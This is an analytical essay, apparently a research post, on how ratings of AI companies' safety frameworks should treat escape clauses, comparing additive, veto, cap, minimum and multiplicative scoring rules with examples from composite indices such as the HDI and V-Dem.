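| Evidence that safeguards keep risk below the accepted level | 3.25% | One of five checklist items says that the company should not judge this by other companies' tolerance for risk |
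| Policy for pausing development | 3.25% | Companies lose marks for leaving the pause to their own discretion |
| Description of the accepted level of risk | 2.3% | Google DeepMind lost marks here for a provision on risk relative to competitors |
| People who can challenge management | 0.8% | OpenAI scored 50%, with a note that its leaders can decide without the advisory group |
| Risk culture | 0.8% | Continuous updates of the framework count in the company's favour |

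Competitor clauses come up mainly under the first criterion, which is worth 3.25 points. Anthropic scored 10% on it, losing 2.9 points. Its competitor clause accounts for at most that much, and probably less, because the checklist has four other items. OpenAI scored 25%, so its clause lowered its score by at most 2.4 points. Google DeepMind had the highest score on this criterion, 50%, for giving more detailed reasoning, for example about how its security levels relate to particular threats. It lost marks for its provision on competitors under a different criterion, which has a smaller weight. The number of points a company loses for a competitor clause therefore depends partly on which criterion the rater records it under.

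The criterion on pausing has a different problem. Four companies, including Meta and xAI, shared the top score of 50%. Stelling and colleagues describe Meta's commitment to stop development as clear, although it applies only to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". The researchers call this heavily hedged but give it the same score, presumably because each commitment falls short in a different way.

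The last row of the table is the strangest for a reader interested in escape clauses, because it gives companies credit for revising their frameworks. A study of risk management can reasonably do this, since a company that keeps revising its framework may well have a healthy attitude to risk. But a company could also use revisions to remove its commitments, and no other criterion limits revisions.

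### Two other ways to combine the items

Other raters of AI developers do simpler or fewer calculations. In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined them a year later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them. A company's score is the share of indicators it met. OpenAI met 25 of 30 and scored 83%, Apple scored 13%, and the average was 53%. These scores measure disclosed conduct, whereas SaferAI's measure wording, so the two aren't directly comparable.

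Every indicator has the same weight, so commitments with more indicators count for more. Public reporting has seven indicators and makes up 23% of the score, while rewards for outsiders who report flaws have two and make up 7%. The protection of model weights has three, or 10%. Meta met none of those three and still scored 67% overall, tying with Amazon for fifth place.

Some of the points in this count mean very little. The commitment on watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated images and sound has four indicators, and the eight companies that made no models generating images or sound received full marks on all four. Those four points equal Apple's entire score. Under an additive rule, points that a company did nothing to earn can offset real failures elsewhere. Anyone who believes that a promise is meaningless if the company can freely use its escape clause will object in the same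 way to the points for the promise's exact threshold.

Wang and colleagues also chose not to deduct points for contradictory behaviour when an indicator was vague. They credited Meta with protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They did this to apply a consistent minimum standard, but question whether such vague commitments mean much. A rater who treated escape clauses the same way would give points for the promise without deducting any for the clause.

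Yes-or-no questions also left room for disagreement. Two of the researchers scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team then discussed the rest. Since each indicator is worth 3.3 points, one changed answer would have broken the five-way tie at 36.7%.

The Future of Life Institute leaves most of the weighting to its reviewers. Its summer 2026 index has 37 indicators in six domains, and a panel of seven experts gives each company a letter grade in each domain. The Institute converts the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them. Because the reviewers choose their own weights within a domain, one of them could give a company's framework an F solely because it contains an escape clause the company can use freely, but averaging would dilute that judgment. If the other six gave the same framework a B, worth 3.0, the average would be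 18/7 = 2.57, which is close to a B-, so one expert's veto would lower the grade by only about one step.

The safety frameworks domain of this index has four indicators with the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions, but Google DeepMind gets a C and Meta a C-, the reverse of SaferAI's order. This might be due to different weights or to newer evidence, since the Institute collected material until June 2026 and both companies had updated their frameworks.

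### Weights as rates of exchange

People usually choose weights by asking how important each item is. Stelling and colleagues, for example, based each weight on their assessment of the criterion's "importance for effective risk management". But Munda and Nardo, who study composite indices, point out that weights in a sum act as rates of exchange. If component i falls by one point, component j has to rise by wᵢ/wⱼ points to keep the total the same.

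The SaferAI weights imply some odd trade-offs. Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 50% for their pause policies and 0% for having a committee of managers that meets regularly to decide on risk. If either had deleted its pause policy, it would have lost 1.6 points. If it had then set up a committee as good as G42's, which scored 90%, it would have regained 1.4 of those points. I doubt that anyone would accept this trade, though each weight looks sensible on its own.

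When points are added, an exit clause can lower a commitment's total by at most w, the weight on exit restrictions, which happens when the score for that component falls from 1 to 0. Strong scores elsewhere can make up the difference. If every developer scores 0 on exit restrictions, the clause does not affect the ranking, because each total is (1 − w) times the score for the rest of the commitment, and this leaves the order unchanged for any w below 1. Nearly every developer can amend its framework with few restrictions, so that power would make almost no difference to an additive ranking, however heavily the rater weighted it.

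### Giving the exit more weight

A defender of addition can reply that a rater who cares about exits should give them more weight. The table shows how the scores of the three invented commitments change as the weight on exit restriction rises and the other three components share the remainder equally. It also includes two extreme cases. D is perfect except for an unrestricted exit, and E has no exit clause but scores 0 on everything else.

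| Commitment | w = 0.25 | w = 0.40 | w = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: strong, with an unrestricted exit | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| B: moderate throughout | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C: strong, with a partly restricted exit | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| D: perfect, with an unrestricted exit | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| E: no exit, and nothing else | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The reply works quite well for A, B and C. A falls below B once w exceeds about 0.31, and at 0.40 the order is C, B, A, which many people would consider right. But D falls below B only if w is greater than 0.4, because D scores 1 − w and B scores 0.6 whatever the weights.

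A weight that large affects every other comparison. E is a promise so vague and weak that it needs no exit clause, and it scores w. When w is 0.40, E scores 0.40 despite committing the developer to nothing, and when w is 0.50, it scores higher than A and the same as D. A developer could then raise its score by deleting the exit clause and making the promise too vague to need one.

The other components also lose much of their influence. If a rater added an exit criterion to SaferAI's 65 and gave it 40% of the total, the pause policy's weight would fall from 3.25% to 1.95%. In the previous section, a generous rater gave Anthropic's amendment power 0.1 because the company keeps a public changelog. At a weight of 40%, that 0.1 would add 4 points, about twice as much as a perfect pause policy. Adding would also protect less against mistakes. In the three-commitment example, misjudging A's exit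 as 0.4 instead of 0 raises its total by 0.10 at equal weights, but by 0.16 when the exit has a weight of 0.40.

A weight of 0.40 is enough only because B is fairly good. To push D below a commitment that scores b on every component, the rater needs w > 1 − b. If b is 0.18, the median in SaferAI's study, the weight on the exit has to exceed 0.82. The score would then depend mostly on the exit, and all the other components together would account for less than a fifth of it.

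## The case for a veto or a minimum rule

If a rater has to put 82% of the weight on one component to rank commitments sensibly, that component is probably more than just one merit among several. Supporters of a veto say this about exit restriction. They argue that a commitment binds a developer only if the developer cannot drop it at will, however precise its thresholds or firm its wording.

### Exit restriction as a necessary condition

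A binding promise requires the developer, at least sometimes, to do something it would rather not do. In the example of the novice and the weapon, a developer whose safeguards are cheap and ready would probably install them without a promise. The promise matters when the safeguards are late and a release is worth a lot of money. If the developer may then drop the commitment for any reason, it has no obligation in the one situation where an obligation would have made a difference. With an exact threshold, everyone knows when the safeguards are due, and a good auditor can confirm whether they are in place, but the developer still isn't obliged to install them. Contract lawyers know this problem from promises whose performance is optional.

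On this view, exit restriction is a necessary condition for a binding commitment. ERIM's *Reduction of complexity*, a short introduction from a management research institute in Rotterdam, explains that other factors cannot compensate if a necessary condition is absent. But a necessary condition need not be sufficient. Commitment E has no exit clause, but it is not a strong promise because it also has no content. The rater therefore still needs scores for everything else.

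Political scientists have had a similar argument about democracy. Goertz and Mahoney (2004), in *Two-Level Theories and Fuzzy Sets*, describe two ways to build such a concept from its parts. The classical way joins the parts with AND, so a country that lacks any one of free elections, civil liberties and broad suffrage is not a democracy. The alternative is family resemblance, where a case belongs if it has enough of the typical features, and no single feature is required. If any two of four features are enough, for instance, each can contribute up to 0.5, and the total is capped at 1. The additive rule works much like this.

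Goertz and Mahoney also give a mixed structure, in which the asterisk means AND and the plus sign means OR:

Y = U ∗ X + U ∗ Z.

Suppose a commitment binds only if its exit is restricted and it has either an exact threshold or an outside check. The restricted exit is then indispensable, while the other two components can substitute for each other. A supporter of the veto needs to defend only this mixed structure, whereas a supporter of the minimum rule has to show that every component is indispensable, which is much harder.

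Researchers cannot tell from the scores alone which structure is right. Munck, Møller and Skaaning, in *Conceptualization and Measurement*, insist that researchers use a theory of the concept to justify how they combine indicators. They point out that many countries today have universal suffrage without much electoral competition, while many in the past had competitive elections in which few people could vote. An average would give both kinds of country middling marks for democracy. Goodman (2015), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Citizenship and Integration Policy*, lists compensability, where a high score on one indicator offsets a low score on another, among the problems of indices that score countries' immigration and citizenship policies.

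Munck and colleagues also distinguish between indicators that are symptoms of a trait and indicators that are parts of it. Radios and televisions per person are symptoms of modernisation, and a researcher could drop either from an index without changing what the index means. If restricted exits and firm wording are both symptoms of how seriously a developer takes safety, a bad score on one is only weak evidence that the developer isn't serious, so averaging is sensible. If they are parts of what makes a promise binding, a rater cannot leave either out. The rater could still add the parts together, however, so a veto depends on the further claim that without a restricted exit there is no obligation for the other parts to strengthen.

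The argument also applies only to scores meant to measure how firmly a developer has bound itself. Good planning doesn't require a restriction on exit, since a company can think carefully about risk and write excellent procedures while keeping the right to abandon them.

### Minimum, veto and cap

Let R be the additive score of all the components, e the score for exit restriction and t the level below which a veto applies. The three simplest non-compensatory rules are then:

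- **Minimum:** S = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).
- **Veto to zero:** S = 0 if e < t; otherwise S = R.
- **Cap:** S = min(R, c) if e < t; otherwise S = R.

The table uses t = 0.1 and a cap of c = 0.3. Scores on the five-row checklist come in steps of 0.1, so only an exit that scores 0 triggers the veto or the cap.

| Commitment | Additive | Minimum | Veto to zero | Cap at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strong, with an unrestricted exit | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
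| B: moderate throughout | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C: strong, with a partly restricted exit | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| D: perfect, with an unrestricted exit | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| E: no exit, and nothing else | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All three rules put A below B, which the additive rule does only if the exit gets a larger weight. They differ on C. Under the minimum, C's exit score of 0.4 becomes its whole score, so C falls behind B even though it is better on everything else. The cap applies only to an unrestricted exit, and C's is partly restricted, so C keeps its 0.70 and comes first. A rater who thinks good terms can outweigh a partly restricted exit should prefer the cap, while the minimum suits one who thinks a promise is never better than its worst term.

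The veto to zero ranks D (0) below E (0.25), although E commits the developer to nothing. The cap gives a more plausible order, but only narrowly, with D at 0.30 and E at 0.25. A supporter of the veto could fix the veto's ranking by adding a second veto for promises whose threshold is too vague to apply, since vagueness also gives the developer a way out. But each added veto brings the rule closer to the minimum rule.

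### The ELECTRE veto

The ELECTRE methods, which researchers have developed since the 1960s for decisions with several criteria, use a veto of another kind. The analyst compares options in pairs and asks whether one is at least as good as the other. The answer is yes if criteria with enough combined weight support it and no criterion opposes it too strongly. A criterion vetoes the claim that option a is at least as good as option b if b beats a on that criterion by more than a set amount, the veto threshold v:

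g(b) − g(a) > v.

Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010), in *Electre Methods*, give an example with four equally weighted criteria, each scored from 0 to 10. One option scores 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4, and the other scores 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. The first has the higher average, 8.125 to 8.100, because its leads on the first three criteria add up to slightly more than its 3.1-point deficit on the fourth. With a veto threshold of 3, the analyst cannot say that the first option is at least as good as the second, however much the first improves on the other three criteria.

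Suppose a rater applies the same method to A, B and C, ignoring differences of 0.1 or less, requiring support from 70% of the weight, and setting a veto threshold of 0.3 for exit restriction only. A is ahead of B on three components, which carry 75% of the weight, but B's exit score is 0.6 higher, so the veto stops A from ranking above B. B cannot rank above A either, because only the exit score supports that ranking. The unexpected result is that C ranks above both A and B, while A and B are left unranked against each other.

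The ELECTRE veto is more cautious than the other rules because it prevents A from beating B without declaring B the winner. That may be right for a reader who finds the two promises hard to compare. The veto also depends on how developers compare with each other. If every developer has an unrestricted exit, nobody is behind on that component and the veto never applies, whereas a veto to zero would give all of them 0.

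The method is less suitable for a published league table. Figueira and colleagues say that it is not adequate when each option must have a score, and that adding or removing one option can reverse the order of two others. A developer might therefore overtake a rival just because a third company had published a framework. Researchers have tried to adapt the approach to public rankings, though. *Non-Compensatory/Non-Linear Composite Indicators for Ranking Countries* (2009) proposes non-compensatory rules for comparing countries, partly to make the assumptions behind the ranking fully explicit.

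### Deciding which components are decisive

The minimum is the easiest of these rules to state, and researchers often use it where the weakest component limits the whole. *Social science concepts* (Goertz, 2006) includes a chapter, written with William Dixon, on substitutability and weakest-link measures. But the minimum makes the large, unstated assumption that a low score on any component is as damaging as a low score on any other.

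A commitment, F, might score 0.9 each for its threshold, wording and exit, but 0 for outside verification because nobody outside the company checks whether it keeps its word. That is a serious fault, but the company still has an obligation that an employee or a regulator could cite if they learned of a breach. Under the minimum, F scores 0, the same as A. Under a veto on the exit, F keeps its additive score of 0.675 and A scores 0. A rater who uses a veto has to choose which component is decisive and defend that choice, while the minimum makes every component decisive without anyone having argued for it.

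The problem gets worse as the list of components grows, because adding a component can lower the minimum but never raise it. If SaferAI had used the minimum over its 65 criteria, its two highest scorers, Anthropic and OpenAI, would both have received 0 because neither had a risk committee.

The assumption is reasonable in some subjects. In a 2015 study of how states treat prisoners of war, Wallace scored captors on six kinds of abuse: execution, torture, denial of legal rights, forced conscription, hazardous labour, and poor housing and food. A captor's overall score was its worst score on any of the six. Wallace chose this rule because each violation is a war crime by itself, so feeding prisoners well could not offset torturing them. AI safety commitments have no comparable law that makes a missing risk committee as bad as a free exit.

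### Gates in food hygiene and AI ratings

Food inspectors in England, Wales and Northern Ireland combine a sum with limits on single scores. Under the Food Hygiene Rating Scheme, an inspector gives a business penalty points in three areas: food handling, the condition of the premises and confidence in management. The total determines the rating, from 5 (best) to 0 (worst), but a business cannot get a particular rating if any single score is too high for that rating.

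| Rating | Total penalty points | Highest single score allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–15 | 5 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 25–30 | 10 |
| 2 | 35–40 | 15 |
| 1 | 45–50 | 20 |
| 0 | Above 50 | No limit |

Suppose an inspector gives a kitchen no penalty points for food handling or premises but 20 for management. A total of 20 would otherwise earn a rating of 4, but the single score of 20 lowers it to 1. If management scored 30, the rating would be 0 instead of the 3 that a total of 30 could earn. The business can correct the faults and ask for another inspection.

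Confidence in management is a fairly close parallel to exit restriction. The management score is about whether a kitchen that is clean on the day of the inspection will stay clean. Because the limits apply to all three scores, the scheme is a softened minimum rather than a veto on one named component. It works partly because there are only three scores and a serious failure on any of them could make somebody ill.

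No published rating of AI developers appears to use a veto, cap or minimum for exit clauses. SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and Wang and colleagues all rely on averages or simple counts.

AI developers should nevertheless be familiar with gates, because an if-then commitment is one. If a model crosses the threshold and its safeguards are inadequate, the developer must not deploy it, no matter how useful the model is or how good the company's other practices are. A rater who used a veto would judge the commitment by the same kind of rule that the developer promised to apply to its models.

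### Improvements that do not show

One objection to these rules is that they hide progress. If Commitment B's author raised the precision of its threshold from 0.6 to 0.9, the average would rise by 0.075 but the minimum would stay at 0.6. To raise the minimum, the author would have to improve all four components. A better auditor would not raise Commitment A's score under the minimum, the veto or the cap.

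Measures of democracy have the same weakness. Cheibub and colleagues criticised Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties, for adding up points across categories. With ten categories of political rights, each scored from 0 to 4, a country can have any of 9,765,625 combinations of scores, many of which give the same total. Their own measure uses yes-or-no tests, and a country must pass all of them to count as a democracy. But with four such tests there are fifteen ways to fail, and a country that narrowly fails one gets the same label as one that fails all four.

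Raters usually break ties with a secondary score, and here they can rank commitments by their minimum first and then by their average. A, D and E all have a minimum of 0, so their averages would rank D first (0.75), then A (0.65) and E (0.25). A's author would get some credit for a better auditor, but only relative to other commitments with a minimum of 0. A supporter of the veto would regard that as a good incentive. If A's author restricted the exit enough to score 0.4, A would rise from 0 to 0.4 under the minimum and from 0.30 to 0.75 under the cap.

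Mazziotta and Pareto (2020), in *Composite Indices Construction*, suggest reporting each case as an interval from its minimum, where nothing can compensate for the worst score, to its average, where high scores fully offset low ones. They tried this on well-being in Italy's twenty regions, with a typical score of 100. Valle d'Aosta had a higher average than Liguria (101.2 to 100.6) but a lower minimum (89.4 to 92.4), so their order depends on the rule. Calabria's minimum, 81.7, was higher than Sicily's average, 81.6, so Calabria ranks ahead however much compensation the rater allows.

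For the invented commitments, the intervals are 0 to 0.65 for A, 0.40 to 0.70 for C, and a single point, 0.60, for B. C is ahead of A at both ends, so a rater can put C above A without choosing between the two rules. B's place does depend on the choice, because B comes last by the average and first by the minimum. Anyone who publishes a ranking that includes B is therefore taking a position on compensation, even if they don't say so.

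A rater can also choose a rule between the two ends. Mazziotta and Pareto use the power mean,

M = (w₁x₁ʳ + w₂x₂ʳ + … + wₙxₙʳ)^(1/r),

which is the ordinary average when r = 1 and approaches the minimum as r falls towards minus infinity. B scores 0.60 for every r because its components are equal. C scores 0.70 at r = 1 and 0.64 at r = −1. At r = −2 it is almost level with B, and below that it falls behind. Every component still counts, so improvements show up in the total. But for any negative r, a single score of 0 brings the whole mean to 0. The power mean therefore helps commitments like C and does nothing for A, or for F, whose only failing was the lack of an outside check.

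### The cliff at the veto level

The other objection is that a small change near the veto's threshold can change the overall score a lot. Suppose the developer that wrote A starts to publish a changelog, and a generous rater gives it half a point in the row for published reasons. The exit score rises from 0 to 0.1, the cap no longer applies, and A's overall score rises from 0.30 to 0.675. Under the additive rule, the same change would add 0.025. A developer could escape the cap with a very small concession, and a rater who misread one sentence could impose or lift it by accident.

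No fact about safety frameworks makes 0.1 the right level. Figueira and colleagues say that veto thresholds have no "true value" and that the analyst and the decision maker construct them together. The same is true of many useful rules, including the limits in the food hygiene scheme, but a jump of 0.375 is still hard to defend to the company that loses by it.

A graded cap removes the jump. Instead of one ceiling for unrestricted exits, the rater sets a ceiling that rises with the exit score. For example, it could start at 0.3 and rise in a straight line until it reaches 1 at an exit score of 0.5:

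S = min(R, 0.3 + 1.4e) for e ≤ 0.5, and S = R above that.

| Exit score e | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible score | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

With the changelog, A now rises from 0.30 to 0.44. ELECTRE has a similar rule. In the example from Figueira and colleagues, a criterion's veto has no weight until the deficit exceeds 2 and full weight once the deficit exceeds 3. The weight increases steadily in between, so a deficit of 2.5 counts as half a veto.

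A rater who grades the cap still has to choose two arbitrary numbers, where the cap starts and where it stops mattering. The starting point at least has a clear meaning, because it is the most a promise can be worth if the developer may drop it at will. Someone who thinks such a promise is worthless should start at 0, and someone who expects staff and customers to hold the developer to its word might start at 0.5 or higher.

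The graded cap is also lenient towards partial exits. C's exit score of 0.4 gives it a ceiling of 0.86, well above its additive score of 0.70. The cap therefore doesn't lower C's score, even though C's exit clause earns less than half the marks on the checklist.

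## The case for multiplying by the strength of the exit clause

A rater who thinks Commitment C should lose something for its exit clause can multiply instead of setting a cap. The argument for multiplying is that exits differ in degree, so their effect on the score should too. A developer that needs a regulator's consent to drop a promise is nearly as bound as one with no exit. A developer that only has to publish an explanation is much less bound, though still more than one that can leave without explaining. On this view, an exit clause reduces the commitment's score by a percentage, so the same clause takes more points from a strong promise than from a weak one.

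### From the average to the minimum

The simplest multiplying rule is the weighted geometric mean, which uses the weights as exponents:

G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ.

With four equally weighted components, the geometric mean is the fourth root of their product. C scores 0.67, slightly less than its arithmetic mean of 0.70. B stays at 0.60 because its components are equal, and A scores 0 because one of its components is 0.

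An improvement raises the geometric mean most where the score is lowest. If component i rises by a small amount Δ, the geometric mean G rises by about wᵢ(G/xᵢ)Δ, which grows as xᵢ shrinks. In Caperna's example of the country with poor sanitation, an extra point for water raises the geometric mean by about 4%, and an extra point for sanitation raises it by about 20%. Gaining a point on water and losing one on sanitation leaves the average unchanged but lowers the geometric mean from 4.9 to 3.4.

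The geometric mean is the limit of the power means used by Mazziotta and Pareto as the exponent r tends to 0. The table adds Commitment D, the perfect promise with an unrestricted exit.

| r | Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | (no common name) | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Tending to 0 | Geometric mean | 0 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0 |
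| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Tending to −∞ | Minimum | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

People who add and people who take the minimum then disagree only about the value of one number, r. Economists would describe this as choosing the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one component can replace another. The elasticity equals 1/(1 − r), so it is infinite for the additive rule, 1 for the geometric mean and 0 for the minimum.

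Values of r between 0 and 1 deserve more attention than they usually get. At r = 0.5, a free exit lowers a commitment's score substantially but doesn't reduce it to zero, and the order is C, B, D, A. The empty Commitment E scores only 0.06, so it doesn't benefit as it did when the additive rule gave the exit more weight.

But a power mean with equal weights treats all the components alike. Commitment F has a tight exit and no outside verification, and at r = 0.5 it scores 0.51, about the same as A. No value of r makes a free exit worse in itself than a missing auditor. Caperna's example of the dishes has the same problem. The geometric mean rightly puts the unsafe but tasty dish last, but it also puts a very safe, dull dish (9 for safety, 2 for taste) below one that scores 5 for both. Mazziotta and Pareto advise using the geometric mean when a reasonable score on every indicator is crucial,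 which is a broader claim than the one about exits.

### The exit factor

A rater who objects only to the exit can take it out of the average and multiply by it. Let e be the exit restriction score from the checklist and Q the mean of the other components. Then

S = e × Q.

The threshold, the wording and the outside check describe what the developer has promised, and e measures how far the developer is bound by that promise. If e is 0.5, every point for the promise counts for half. Multiplying by e is the graded version of the structure in which a restricted exit is indispensable and the other components can substitute for one another.

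| Commitment | Additive | Geometric | Exit factor | Exit factor, floor of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strong, with an unrestricted exit | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| B: moderate throughout | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| C: strong, with a partly restricted exit | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| D: perfect, with an unrestricted exit | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| E: no exit, and nothing else | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
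| F: strong, but with no outside check | 0.675 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.555 |

Under the exit factor, E scores 0 because a promise with no content cannot bind a developer. The veto to zero wrongly ranked E above D. F keeps most of its value, since an unaudited promise still binds the developer that made it.

The exit factor also puts B ahead of C, unlike the geometric mean, because it gives the exit more influence. In the geometric mean, C's exit score of 0.4 becomes 0.4^0.25, or about 0.80, which cuts C's total by about a fifth compared with having no exit clause. As a factor, the same score cuts it by 60%. The exit factor ranks commitments much as a geometric mean would if the exit had half the weight, so it is less neutral than it may look to a rater.

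The last column of the table softens the discount by giving it a floor, f, which is the share of a promise's value that survives an unrestricted exit:

S = (f + (1 − f)e) × Q.

With f = 0.25, even a promise with a free exit keeps a quarter of its value. A's score rises to 0.22, and hiring the better auditor, which added nothing under the veto, now adds 0.017. C also overtakes B, although neither the commitments nor the grades of their exits have changed. B scores 0.36 + 0.24f and C scores 0.32 + 0.48f, so C ranks higher only if a freely revocable promise keeps more than a sixth of its value.

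We can compare how strict these rules are by how restricted A's exit would have to be for A to overtake B. A is already ahead under the additive rule. Its exit score would have to exceed 0.20 under the geometric mean, 0.31 under the exit factor with a floor of 0.25, 0.42 under the plain exit factor and 0.60 under the minimum.

Multiplying a mean by a separate factor has precedent. In *A new class of composite indicators*, Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) multiply a power mean by a penalty for uneven scores. In the simplest case, r = 1, the penalty factor is 1 minus the squared coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which would give C 0.65, B 0.60 and A 0.43. The order is sensible and no score falls to 0. But the penalty depends on the spread of all the scores, so F, whose only fault is the missing auditor, falls to 0.45, close to A. The penalty therefore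 resembles the exit factor only in the form of the equation, because an exit factor takes points off for a stated reason that a rater has to defend.

### The Human Development Index

The best-known switch from adding to multiplying came in 2010, when the United Nations Development Programme changed the formula for its Human Development Index. The index combines a country's life expectancy, education and income, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It had been the arithmetic mean of the three for twenty years, and it is now their geometric mean.

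Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), in *Measuring Wellbeing*, explained why the office that produces the index changed its formula. The old formula let a high score in one dimension make up for a low one in another at a constant rate, so the priority given to health did not depend on how healthy the country already was. They still wanted to allow some compensation, because a disabled person who has difficulty communicating may overcome it through education or with money for equipment. But schooling has little relevance to someone who is starving. The geometric mean lies between full compensation and none. It also has the advantage over the other power means that multiplying one component by a constant leaves the ranking of countries unchanged.

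The economist Martin Ravallion then calculated how much extra income a country would need under the new formula to keep the same score after losing one year of life expectancy (*Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, 2011). For Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, the answer was $0.51 per person per year. A policy that shortened the average life there by a year and raised annual income by 52 cents per person would therefore have counted as an improvement in human development. In the richest countries, a year of life expectancy was worth about $9,000. The highest valuation was more than 17,000 times the lowest, while average income differed by a factor of 460.

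The index takes the logarithm of income, with a minimum of $163, and sets the minimum for life expectancy at 20 years. For a country with income y and life expectancy T, the value of one year is then approximately

v = y × ln(y/163) / (T − 20).

As income approaches $163, the logarithm approaches 0 and so does the value of a year of life. In a hypothetical country with an income of $180 and a life expectancy of 45, a year of life is valued at $0.71. The arithmetic mean with the same limits would give about $18.50. Ravallion also found that the switch to the geometric mean, not the new limits, caused most of the fall in poor countries.

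The new index's valuation of extra schooling was also odd. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that it was many times the economic return to that schooling.

Rodríguez (2010), in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, had already replied for the UN office. He argued that the index measures capabilities, roughly what people are able to do and be, so its rates of exchange should not be read as the value of a life. He said the huge gap shows only that income adds very little to capabilities in rich countries. He also played down the effect on Africa, whose average score was 62.3% of the world's under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one. A rejoinder in NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) called the downward revision for low-scoring countries sizeable and urged the UN office to think harder about which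 trade-offs it wanted.

Rodríguez's reply works better for the $9,000 than for the 51 cents. Defending the 51 cents means believing that people with almost no income can do very little with a longer life. Klugman and Kovacevic say something like this. They treat the minimum values as the level below which a society would not be expected to survive, and argue that people close to that level in one respect benefit less from improvements in others. The defence therefore depends on whether $163 is that level. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, found Ravallion's criticism compelling, but the UN office kept the geometric mean.

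Sensible trade-offs between an index's components don't guarantee sensible rankings. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* compares the Human Development Index with Ravallion's preferred alternative. The alternative has more reasonable trade-offs but ranks countries less plausibly.

Ravallion's test is easy to apply to exit clauses. Suppose A's exit score is 0.1 and the developer adds a restriction that raises it to 0.2, which is one half-mark on the checklist. Under the geometric mean, the developer could then cut its threshold precision score from 0.9 to 0.45 and keep the same total. Under the plain exit factor, it could halve the average of the other three components. Few people would accept either exchange. With a floor of 0.25, the average could fall only from 0.87 to 0.70, which is still generous but easier to defend. Under the additive rule with equal weights, the half-mark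 would offset a drop of only 0.1 in threshold precision.

### V-Dem's index of electoral democracy

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, faced the same dispute and adopted both answers. Its electoral democracy index has five components: elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association, the share of adults who can vote, and freedom of expression. *Measuring Electoral Democracy with V-Dem Data* (Teorell, Coppedge and colleagues, 2016) makes the same distinction between parts and symptoms as Munck and colleagues. It recommends taking the minimum or multiplying when every part is necessary, and taking the maximum when any one part is enough.

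The project's researchers found serious arguments for both multiplying and adding. The argument for multiplying is that the right to vote means little where the government makes up the results. The researchers preferred a product to the minimum because it uses information from every component. The argument for adding is that some authoritarian governments lift censorship before they hold a first real election. People can then speak more freely, but a product would record no change because the score for elections is still 0.

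V-Dem therefore calculates an additive score and a multiplicative score and averages them:

S = ½ × (weighted sum) + ½ × (product).

In the sum, elected officials and voting rights count half as much as each of the other components, because a country can score well on them just by having the right formal institutions. Each score separated countries that the other rated similarly. Where the product was 0, the sum could be as high as 0.77, and where the sum was above 0.80, the product ranged from 0.16 to 0.90. Our World in Data's *Electoral democracy index* describes combining the two as a compromise that lets strong components partly compensate for weak ones but still penalizes the weakest. The V-Dem Institute's *Structure of V-Dem Indices, Components, and Indicators* (2026) shows that the project has kept this method.

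V-Dem's censorship example has a close parallel in AI safety, where a developer may hire an auditor years before it gives up its power to amend the framework.

Copying V-Dem's formula exactly would be unwise, though, because it multiplies the components without taking a root, so the product shrinks as components are added. B's four scores of 0.6 multiply to 0.13, and 65 scores of 0.9 would multiply to about 0.001. With equal weights in the sum, the formula gives C 0.45, D 0.38, B 0.36 and A 0.33. D scores slightly higher than B because B's product is so small.

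A better adaptation would average Q, the promise's score with the exit ignored, and eQ, its score after the full discount. Equal weights give (0.5 + 0.5e) × Q, which is the exit factor with a floor of 0.5. Other floors change the weights, so a floor of 0.25 gives 25% to Q and 75% to eQ. A rater who is unsure which score is right can use the floor to express that uncertainty. With a floor of 0.5, C scores 0.56, D 0.50, B 0.48 and A 0.43. A perfect promise with a free exit scores below B only if the floor is less than about 0.47.

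### When one score is zero

A single 0 makes a geometric mean 0. Caperna defines it only for positive numbers, and Mariani and colleagues restrict their power means in the same way. A rater could replace each 0 with a small positive number, but the score then depends heavily on which number they choose. If A's exit scores 0.01 instead of 0, A's geometric mean rises from 0 to 0.28. At 0.05 it is 0.42, and at 0.1 it is 0.50. A rater who meant a free exit to bring the score close to 0 could end up giving A half marks. The exit factor is much less sensitive, with scores of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09 for the same three replacements.

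When a score has many components, the geometric mean shares the minimum rule's worst fault, because one missing item, such as a risk committee, brings the whole score to 0. The exit factor avoids this because all the other criteria are averaged, so a 0 on one of them lowers the score by a limited amount.

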